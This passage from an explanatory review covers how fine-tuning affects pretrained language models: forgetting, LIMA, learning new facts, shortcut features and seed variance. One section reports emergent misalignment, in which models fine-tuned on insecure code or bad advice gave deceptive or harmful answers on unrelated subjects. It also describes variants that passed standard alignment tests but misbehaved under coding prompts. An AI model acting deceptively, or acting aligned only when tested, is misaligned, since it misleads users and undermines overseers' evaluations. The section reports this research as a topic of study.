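A probe may stop working after fine-tuning because the feature it detected has been erased or because that feature has become harder to read. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built toy networks to find out whether fine-tuning erases a model's abilities or only makes them harder to detect.

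They pretrained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. In the main experiment, pretraining mostly involved counting the letter a, and fine-tuning then taught the network to count b. But the researchers had rigged some of the fine-tuning data so that every string contained exactly one more b than a. The network could get these right by computing

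count of b = count of a + 1,

which needs only a small addition to an ability it already had. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper.

Several tests suggested that networks fine-tuned to count b's had learned a small change that hid their ability to count a's without removing it. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons from a fine-tuned network made it better at counting a's again and worse at counting b's. Probes could still read the number of a's from its vectors. When the researchers trained it once more to count a's, it relearned the skill in about 3,000 updates. A network first trained to count b's took 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher of the two learning rates they tried.

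In a similar test, they took networks that write short children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop producing plot twists. With one fine-tuning method, twists fell to 12% of stories, the same rate as for a network pretrained on stories without twists. They then trained both networks to write twists. After 30 updates, 56% of the fine-tuned network's stories had a twist, against 31% for the network pretrained without them. After 300 updates, the figures were 69% and 44%. The fine-tuned network's ability to write twists had evidently survived the training to remove them.

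These are toy networks, and their old abilities survived best at the lower learning rate. The higher rate seriously damaged some of them. But the counting networks went through up to 10,000 fine-tuning updates, about a hundred times as many as the running example. It would be surprising if fine-tuning on 1,000 reviews at the usual low learning rate did much more damage.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* finds a partly similar pattern in real models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It compares parent models with versions that their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the training sets were not small. In the largest model, the vectors of the parent and the fine-tuned version were almost the same up to layer 56, with a similarity above 0.98, where 1 means identical. The similarity then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. In a separate fine-tuning run on a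 13-billion-parameter model, the last layer's weights changed about twice as much as those of the early layers.

The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train, though. The paper also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. On grade-school maths problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 37.5% when LoRA adapted a single block of intermediate layers and 28% when it adapted all layers. The smallest model scored 13.5% when LoRA adapted only the final block and 19% when it adapted all layers. Training the final block should have worked better if fine-tuning only had to attach a wrapper near the output.

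### How much a model forgets

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the damage in another way. They fine-tuned text-predicting models on new kinds of text, such as scientific papers or emails, and checked how much worse the models became at predicting their original pretraining text. From 1,500 runs they derived the formula

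L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + B · p) · N)^α + E.

L₀ and L are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning. D is the number of tokens in the fine-tuning set, and N is the number of parameters. Some runs mixed a little pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, and p is its share of that data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text.

For scientific papers, the fit gave A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. The table shows the rise in loss calculated from these values.

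| Model | 300,000 tokens | 30 million tokens | 30 million tokens, with 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Small models forget much more than large ones, and forgetting increases with the size of the fine-tuning set. Mixing in 1% of pretraining text offsets roughly a hundredfold increase in the fine-tuning data. Some forgetting, the constant E, remains even for a very large model with very little data. Bethune and colleagues explain that pretraining ends with a very low learning rate, and raising it again for fine-tuning undoes some of the improvement made at the end of pretraining, whatever the new text is.

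They stopped each run when the model began to get worse on unseen text of the new kind. With more data this happens later, so the weights go through more updates and can drift further from the parent. This is their explanation for the effect of D, and it agrees with what Mehrafarin and colleagues found.

DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, is near the end of the range where models forget most. But 1,000 reviews of 20 words come to far fewer than 300,000 tokens, and the review classifier learns to predict labels rather than text. The formula therefore can't be used to estimate how much the classifier will forget, though it does give a reason to expect little forgetting as long as training is short.

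### A thousand examples make an assistant

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis. As stated there, alignment (here, fine-tuning a model to be a helpful assistant) teaches the model which formats to use with people, so a small set of examples should be enough.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, on exactly 1,000 prompts with good answers. Of these, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, the researchers wrote 200 themselves, and 50 came from an existing collection of tasks. Human raters then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google's Bard's in 58%. Raters also tended to prefer LIMA to a model fine-tuned from the same parent on 52,000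 examples. The commercial assistants were the versions available in April 2023, so the results are now useful mainly for comparing training sets.

LIMA's original training set contained no conversations, and only 45.2% of its replies in test conversations were excellent. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and fine-tuned the parent again, the share rose to 76.1%. They argue that 30 examples could hardly teach a model to converse, so the ability must have come from pretraining. That is plausible, but the result also shows that 30 examples can substantially change what a model does.

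Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) that raters who compare chatbot answers mostly see style. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of the task they wanted to test. On grade-school maths, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. On questions that require combining two facts, the scores were 21% and 36%. The parent and the number of examples were the same, so the differences must come from what the examples contained.

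They also asked GPT-4o to pick the better answer to each maths question, using the prompt from the LIMA study. It preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24% of the time, although the maths version was right three times as often. A chatty answer can evidently win a preference test even when it is wrong. This limits LIMA's results to the kind of quality that raters notice, but doesn't make them false.

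Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the size of the training set from 100 to 10,000 examples, or as many as a task had. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b depends on the model and the task. An analysis of wrong answers by GPT-4o suggested why the two sides could both find support. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples. Errors of reasoning kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 maths problems and 2,700 two-fact questions. The curves for different parents did not cross, so a parent that was better at a task to begin with stayed ahead after fine-tuning. The examples improved the ability, and the ranking was inherited.

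Rising accuracy still doesn't prove that the examples created a new ability, since they may have made an existing one more reliable. In the work on task complexity, a program too short to contain much mathematics greatly raised a model's score on the same test. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility when they write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". The distinction may not matter much to someone using the model, because an ability that stays hidden until after several thousand training examples is of little use in a classifier trained on 1,000.

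### Teaching new facts

Facts about new events allow a cleaner test, because a model can't have learned about an event from text that predates it. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ended, and fine-tuned the model on a question and answer about each. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 65% on those same questions, and from 12% to 37% on follow-up questions that required using the new facts. For example, one fact was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the follow-up question was who that artist's father is.

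A version first trained on 2,700 two-fact questions did better, reaching 81% and 55%. So 100 examples can teach a model new facts, but how well it uses them depends on what it could already do.

Teaching a model new facts can also damage its recall of old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on about 6,000 questions with short factual answers. They had first asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

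With a training set that was half known and half unknown, the model learned the known half quickly and the unknown half slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had picked up only a small fraction of the unknown facts. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and accuracy had dropped from 43.0% to 38.8%. Across all their training sets, a simple equation described the results fairly well:

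accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u.

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, u is the corresponding share for unknown facts, and accuracy is in per cent. Fitting unknown facts lowers accuracy by about as much as fitting known facts raises it.

The worst case was a training set that contained only unknown facts. Accuracy on facts that the parent had known very well was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. Fine-tuning introduced these errors, since the parent had been able to answer the questions. It removed the answers or at least made them harder to retrieve.

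Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. But they argue that fine-tuning teaches more than style. A model trained on facts that the parent always got right scored 40.5% on the test, while one trained on facts that the parent got right only sometimes scored 43.6%, even though both training sets had the same format. Replacing the answers to training questions the parent couldn't answer with "I don't know" led the model to decline about 40% of the test questions, but it got 61.8% of the rest right and no longer deteriorated with long training.

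A follow-up study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the unknown facts cause the damage. It repeated the experiment with newer models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, slightly above the small range. In the main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when the unknown facts were left out of training.

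They then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names resembling real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With 1,000,000 invented places, training on the name-like ones lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points. Training on the codes lowered it by at most 4, so neither a lack of storage space nor the mere habit of answering unfamiliar questions could explain the larger drop. With 10,000 places, they also tried two mixtures of name and code.

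| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities in the parent | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Mostly name-like | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The middle column compares vectors from before any fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory in which each subject has a vector that serves as its key. When an update teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece, it also shifts the answer for Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to

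learning rate × push towards "Greece" × overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan.

If the overlap is near zero, Milan is safe. If it is large and there are many such updates, Greece may eventually overtake Italy.

This error needs both the new facts and the parent's tendency to give similar names similar vectors, as in the joint pattern from the invented table of polite complaints. The parent on its own places Milan in Italy, and the same fine-tuning with random codes would hardly change that.

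This loss of accuracy on old facts is also largely preventable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself, saved after one pass through the known facts. The penalty cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. When they did not want the model to learn new facts, they froze the parts of the network that store most of them and trained only the attention layers, which combine information from different words. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones stayed at 93.1%.

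### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on insecure code can change how a model answers questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or deceptive ones, to a broad range of questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

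Other researchers have also found that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), this training raised GPT-4o's misalignment by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on a general test. Training data without code can have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports similar experiments with 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each of several fields, and the advice in every field caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

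It is hard to call this refinement, because training on only 6,000 narrow code examples changed the model's behaviour across subjects they never mentioned. But those examples can't contain instructions for being deceptive about other subjects, so the content of the deceptive answers must come largely from what the model had already learned.

The leading explanation, which reconciles the two observations, is that fine-tuning selects a character (or persona) that the parent already had. Pretraining text contains the words of many kinds of people, including careless and malicious ones, and a model has to represent their characters to predict the text well. Someone who hands over flawed code without a warning is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, so the quickest way to fit the examples may be to make an untrustworthy character more active everywhere.

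Some evidence fits the idea that a character causes the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the internal activity that test questions produced in models before any narrow fine-tuning. They could use this activity to predict how well aligned the answer to each question would be after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity for training prompts and test questions in overlapping directions, as one would expect if it had changed something general. But predicting where misalignment will appear does not establish that a character causes it. The average scores after fine-tuning also usually differed from those of the pretrained model, so the parent alone did not determine them.

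A rival account is that fine-tuning undoes the extensive alignment training that GPT-4o and similar assistants have already had. If that training added only a wrapper around the pretrained model, more fine-tuning could remove it, and Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that people might do this by accident. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a finding that the internal activity of misaligned models moves back towards that of the pretrained parent, and uses it to explain why the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment. Both accounts could be true, because removing a wrapper could allow another character to emerge. They differ on whether the model had to learn anything about character from the insecure code, and the evidence here doesn't settle that.

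The effect varies between parents. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four model families it tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds each, and found that some became significantly misaligned with both seeds and others with only one. It also cites a study that found no misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The title suggests that too much training causes the misalignment, which would fit the BERT results and the experiments on facts, where damage grew with the number of updates.

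The mix of training data also matters. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed the insecure code with examples of good behaviour. The resulting versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed well aligned on standard tests. But they sometimes gave misaligned answers when the instructions at the start of a conversation concerned coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code in the training set rose.

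Emergent misalignment therefore depends on both the parent and a few thousand examples. A review classifier outputs only a pair of scores, so it can't give deceptive answers about other subjects. But its training labels could also strengthen a broader distinction than the person who chose the examples intended, such as one the parent already makes between formal and informal writing.

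## When the examples fit several rules, what decides which one the model learns?

Suppose someone fine-tunes DistilBERT on 200 film reviews, half positive and half negative. By accident, every negative review contains the word "not" and no positive review does. The classifier could learn to judge whether the reviewer liked the film or to look for "not", and either rule would fit the training set perfectly. The rules disagree only on positive reviews that contain "not" and negative reviews that don't, and the training set has neither.

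| Review | In the training set? | Sentiment rule | "Not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | Yes, this kind | Positive | Positive |
| This is not worth seeing | Yes, this kind | Negative | Negative |
| Not a dull moment | No | Positive | Negative |
| A dull, lazy film | No | Negative | Positive |

Either rule can bring the training loss close to zero, so the labels don't determine which one the model learns. The word "not" is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A model's tendency to learn one rule when several fit the data is called its inductive bias.

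A simplified case shows how a parent can supply this bias. Let the encoder stay frozen, and let its summary vector contain only two numbers. The first is −3 if the review contains "not" and +3 if it doesn't. The second is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The classifier computes

score = a × (first number) + b × (second number)

and calls the review positive if the score is above zero. If a and b start at zero, the simplest form of training changes each in proportion to the size of the number it multiplies, so a is always three times b. For "Not a dull moment", the score is 3b × (−3) + b × 1 = −8b, and the classifier wrongly calls it negative. With a parent that marked sentiment by ±3 and "not" by ±1, the same 200 reviews would produce the right rule.

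Now add two reviews like "Not a dull moment" to the training set. To get all 202 right, b has to be more than three times a. But the two counterexamples hardly affect the first update, after which a is still 2.9 times b. As the classifier becomes confident about the other 200 reviews, they contribute less to each update and the two counterexamples contribute more. Enough updates would correct the rule, but a short run may end first. (Real fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so the arithmetic is only a guide.)

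### Easy features and counterexamples

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether the same two factors, the parent's vectors and the number of counterexamples, predict what real models do. They called the feature that determines the correct label the target, t, and the shortcut s. Their measure of the evidence against the shortcut is

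s-only rate = (training examples with s but without t) / (all training examples).

In the review example, t is an unfavourable opinion and s is the word "not", so the two added reviews give an s-only rate of 2/202, or about 1%.

To measure how easily a model picks up a feature, they used its minimum description length, or MDL. This is the number of bits it takes to send someone the feature's labels if they already have the texts and the parent. The researchers train a classifier on a first block of examples and use its predictions to compress the labels of the next block. They then retrain it on both blocks, compress a third, and so on. If the feature is easy, the classifier soon predicts well and the total is small. The classifier may change the parent's weights as it trains, so MDL reflects how quickly fine-tuning can pick up a feature, which is not quite the same as what a probe can read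 from frozen vectors. The ratio

MDL(s) / MDL(t)

is above 1 if the target is easier than the shortcut.

The first test used a small network without pretraining and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the network learned the right rule even when only 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training set.

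In the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on only 2,000 sentences to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one task, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the shortcut, so it is a counterexample. They built 20 such pairs of features and varied the share of counterexamples in the training set (the s-only rate) from 0 to 50%. For each pair, they noted the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model got almost everything right.

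The easier the target was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the required rate of counterexamples, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 (a text-generating model from Google) and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier than the shortcut, T5 learned the right rule without counterexamples.

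The parents had the features they needed, since BERT and T5 learned every target rule with more than 99% accuracy when tested on it in isolation. A classifier can therefore make systematic errors because its parent makes the wrong feature easier to use, even though the right one is available. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that is too hard to extract after pretraining.

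These are correlations, and the researchers say they have not shown that ease of extraction is the cause. Someone could test that by training a parent on an extra task that makes one feature easier to extract, then fine-tuning it on the same 2,000 sentences. The sentences also came from templates, with one target and one shortcut each, whereas real reviews contain many shortcuts.

The pattern may extend beyond labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its outputs. It also cites a finding that large models pick up misleading correlations from examples in a prompt, even though prompting doesn't change their weights.

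### Learning to use grammar takes more text than learning to detect it

If the parent influences the choice of rule, more pretraining might improve that choice. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-Base, which they estimated was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

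They fine-tuned every parent on 20 ambiguous tasks with 10,000 training sentences each, which is at the upper end of the small range. Each task paired one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every sentence with the first label had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every sentence with the second label had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features, so the label the classifier chose showed which rule it had learned.

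Only RoBERTa-Base showed a consistent tendency towards the grammatical rules, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. Classifiers fine-tuned from the other parents mostly followed surface rules. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples in 10,000 at which the grammatical rule overtakes the surface rule |
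|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already overtaking with none |

Nearly all the parents could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one that fit the examples, though those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two features. The comparison leaves out the runs that failed this check. So the parents learned to detect most of the grammatical features from fairly little text, but needed far more before a classifier built from them would use those features by default.

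The result for single words is encouraging for the review classifier. When the rival rule was whether a sentence contained "the", classifiers fine-tuned from RoBERTa-Base usually learned the grammatical rule even without counterexamples, although looking for one common word seems much simpler. But the results depended heavily on the kind of shortcut. Without counterexamples, most classifiers ignored sentence length but followed capitalisation if the sentences with one label were in title case.

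By the swap test, both the parent and the training sentences affect which rule the model learns in these experiments. Switching parents can change the rule even when the 10,000 sentences stay the same, and so can changing 100 sentences without switching parents. The amount of pretraining text may not fully explain the differences between parents, because the networks also varied in size and RoBERTa-Base had learned from news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia.

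### One parent, a hundred classifiers

The random seed can affect which rule a classifier learns, even when the parent and the training set are fixed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same copy of BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. MNLI, the inference task from earlier in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, has about 393,000 training examples, so a shortage of data did not cause the variation between runs.

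On ordinary MNLI questions, the classifiers all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of questions designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any other that contains all its words. This usually works on MNLI. Lovering and colleagues note that 90% of the training examples with this kind of overlap are labeled "entailment". But it fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

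The table covers HANS questions on which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
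| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Some runs got every swapped sentence wrong, while others got about two thirds of them right. The parent can't explain that difference, because every run started from the same one. All 100 classifiers got nearly all of the passive sentences in the last row wrong, which suggests a common cause. It could be the parent, the MNLI examples or a combination of the two, and McCoy and colleagues varied neither.

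The runs also shared many of their ordinary errors. All 100 classifiers answered 6,526 of the 9,815 MNLI questions correctly and 526 wrongly. A typical run made about 1,570 errors, so roughly a third of its errors occurred in every run, and the rest depended at least partly on the seed. Some of the 526 questions that every run got wrong arguably have the wrong label in the dataset. Others require world knowledge, such as how long a forearm is.

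McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and that the seed determines which one it reaches. A stronger inductive bias, or training data with more of the missing sentence types, should reduce the variation between seeds. In the toy reviews, for example, adding a few favourable reviews with "not" rules out one of the two solutions.

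### When a run simply fails

The random seed can also make a run fail completely. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, studied runs in which fine-tuned BERT-Large did no better than always giving the most common label. In these runs, the adjustments to the lower layers shrank to almost nothing, and the training loss stayed near 0.69, the value for an untrained head. Because the classifier hadn't learned the task, its errors are weak evidence of what the parent knew.

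Mosbach and colleagues tested whether small training sets cause such failures, as people often claim. They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from each of three tasks, with 25 seeds per task. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than with the full sets. When they trained for as many updates as with the full sets, only one run failed across the three tasks. These classifiers were about as stable as those trained on the full sets, though less accurate.

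To remedy this, they trained for 20 passes instead of three and used a standard correction that keeps the first updates small. The table gives average scores over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. The three tasks use different scoring scales, all with a maximum of 100.

| Task | Training examples | Usual recipe | Longer recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (RTE) | 2,491 | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
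| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,669 | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 8,551 | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

With the usual recipe, the average run on RTE scored below 53, the score from always giving the most common answer. Someone who saw only one of those runs might have concluded that BERT-Large had learned nothing useful for the task, although the same parent and data could produce a score of 67.

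Longer training may have a downside, since Mehrafarin and colleagues found that more updates change more of the encoder. But Mosbach and colleagues found that failed runs damaged BERT's original ability to predict words much more than successful runs did. In both, the damage was mostly in the top 10 or so of the 24 layers. They saw no failed runs with BERT-Base. DistilBERT is even smaller, so outright failure is probably a minor concern for the running example.

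### Lucky runs and lucky tests

Some differences in test accuracy between seeds are partly due to the limited size of the test set. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test reviews are borderline, and each run has an even chance of getting any one of them right. A run will typically get about 5 more or fewer than 50 of them right, which shifts its test accuracy by about half a percentage point, even if every run would do equally well on a very large number of new reviews.

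Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found a way to remove this effect. It works roughly as follows:

true variance ≈ variance of test accuracy − variance expected from independent errors.

The last term is how much the total number of errors would vary if each test question were answered wrong independently of the others, at the rate observed for that question over many runs.

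Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase task with about 3,700 examples. For BERT-Base, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated true spread was only 0.21, so about 7% of the variance was real. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so about 86% was real. Choosing the best of many runs is therefore worthwhile with BERT-Large but nearly useless with BERT-Base, where the runs in the top 15% on one set of questions did only 0.09% better than average on another.

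For tasks with two labels, Jordan also derived a formula for the variation to expect when all runs are equally good:

variance ≈ error rate / (2 × number of test examples).

A review classifier with a 12% error rate and 1,000 test reviews would have a standard deviation of √(0.12/2,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on image classifiers, so it is only a rough guide for reviews. Still, it suggests that a one-point difference between two parents with a single run each is weak evidence of inheritance.

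Runs that are about equally accurate on familiar data can behave differently on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers and estimated that the true spread in their accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Why the spread was larger on sketches remains unknown. The difference was much smaller than on HANS, but in both cases the classifiers varied more on unfamiliar material.

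### Parents that differ only by chance

McCoy and colleagues guessed that their classifiers would have varied even more if each had started from a separately pretrained BERT. Testing this requires parents with the same architecture and training text but different seeds, and few exist because pretraining is expensive.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues made 25 such parents for *The MultiBERTs* (2021). Each is a copy of BERT-Base, pretrained on books and Wikipedia for two million updates, with its own starting weights and order of the text. They fine-tuned every parent five times on each of eight standard tasks, the smallest of which has about 2,500 training examples. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies. It beat all of them at recognising questions that mean the same thing, and did worse than them at finding answers in a passage.

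A finding about "BERT" may therefore reflect chance in how one copy turned out. Sellam and colleagues also used the set to study gender bias in systems that resolve pronouns, and warn that a single parent may not reveal the effects they measured. The MultiBERTs suit the swap test unusually well because they share an architecture and the content of their pretraining text. If swapping one for another changes a fault by more than changing the fine-tuning seed does, neither the architecture nor that content can explain the change.

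In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) used many more parents but much smaller ones. They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text described 5,175 cities, each identified only by a code, in statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728". The text never gave the cities' coordinates, so to predict the distances, angles and other relations in it, a network had to form something like a map in its vectors.

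Fine-tuning then taught the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalization test mixed cities from the two groups and counted answers within 10 degrees as correct. The researchers ran about 33,000 updates with 128 examples each, or 4.2 million examples counting repeats, compared with 3,000 for three passes through the 1,000 reviews.

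All 278 parents finished pretraining with losses within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, their best accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park set a threshold of 0.205 for any real generalization, and 216 of the 278 failed to reach it.

Accuracy on familiar cases was a poor guide to whether a parent would generalize. The median accuracy was 0.89, and parents that never generalized fitted the familiar cases as well as parents that did. Across all the parents, accuracy on familiar cases correlated only moderately with generalization (0.51). Pretraining loss was no better at identifying the best parents. Of the 27 parents with the lowest loss, only two were among the best 15. When the researchers stopped pretraining each network at nearly the same loss, the scores after fine-tuning still ranged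 from 0.08 to 0.45.

Yang and Park took the starting weights and data orders from ten seeds and pretrained a network with every combination. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights, so neither alone made a good parent.

### Is 90% of the variation inherited?

To separate the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the fine-tuning seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the parents with 14 seeds each. They attribute 89.9% of the variance in generalization to the pretraining seed. But they had chosen the seven parents to cover the whole range from worst to best, which exaggerates the differences between parents.

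They repeated the analysis with 43 parents picked at random and ten fine-tuning seeds each, and the share fell to 73.6%. This is the better estimate for their population of networks. The calculation is

share = (variance between parents) / (variance between parents + variance between runs).

In the random sample, the standard deviation was 0.036 between parents and 0.021 between runs with the same parent. If the standard deviation between runs had been twice as large and the one between parents unchanged, differences between parents would have accounted for only about 42% of the total variance.

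Neither percentage can therefore be carried over to a review classifier. Runs of BERT-Large on a few thousand examples can vary widely, and the parents people choose between differ in more than their seeds. The share also varied within the study. The best and worst parents gave fairly steady results, but one in the middle scored from 0.09 to 0.31, depending on the fine-tuning seed.

### Transplanting a map

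The results so far show that the parent mattered, but not what it was about the good parents that helped. Yang and Park therefore copied the vectors of a good parent, the teacher, into a poor one, the recipient. They trained the recipient on ordinary pretraining text with a penalty,

penalty = ‖h₅(recipient) − h₅(teacher)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two networks' vectors after the fifth layer. They then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task and kept the penalty in place. For comparison, they trained other copies of the recipient to imitate the teacher's outputs, meaning its probabilities for the next character, and not its vectors.

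Two recipients were ordinary parents that had generalized poorly. The third had a more serious defect. Its pretraining text contained nothing relating a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, so it had learned two separate maps, with little information about how they fit together.

| Treatment | Poor parent 1 | Poor parent 2 | Parent with separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
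| Imitating the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's vectors | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Models that imitated a teacher's outputs behaved more like the teacher during pretraining, but did not generalize better later. Two parents can give similar answers and still differ in how well they adapt to a new task, so judging a parent only by the words it predicts can be misleading.

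Yang and Park took parents that had separate maps for two groups of cities and trained them further on the original seven tasks, this time including statements that linked the groups. The maps smeared into each other but did not merge, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold after fine-tuning. The true success rate could still be as high as 11%, but in these runs the same kind of information that had helped during pretraining did not help afterwards.

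In another experiment, the researchers gave somewhat different networks every city's true coordinates during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Generalization rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, generalization stayed at 0.17, so the benefit came from the coordinates being correct.

The transplant is weaker evidence about inheritance than it first appears, because the teacher also influences fine-tuning. When Yang and Park removed the penalty after the first stage, ordinary fine-tuning apparently damaged the new map. One recipient reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10.

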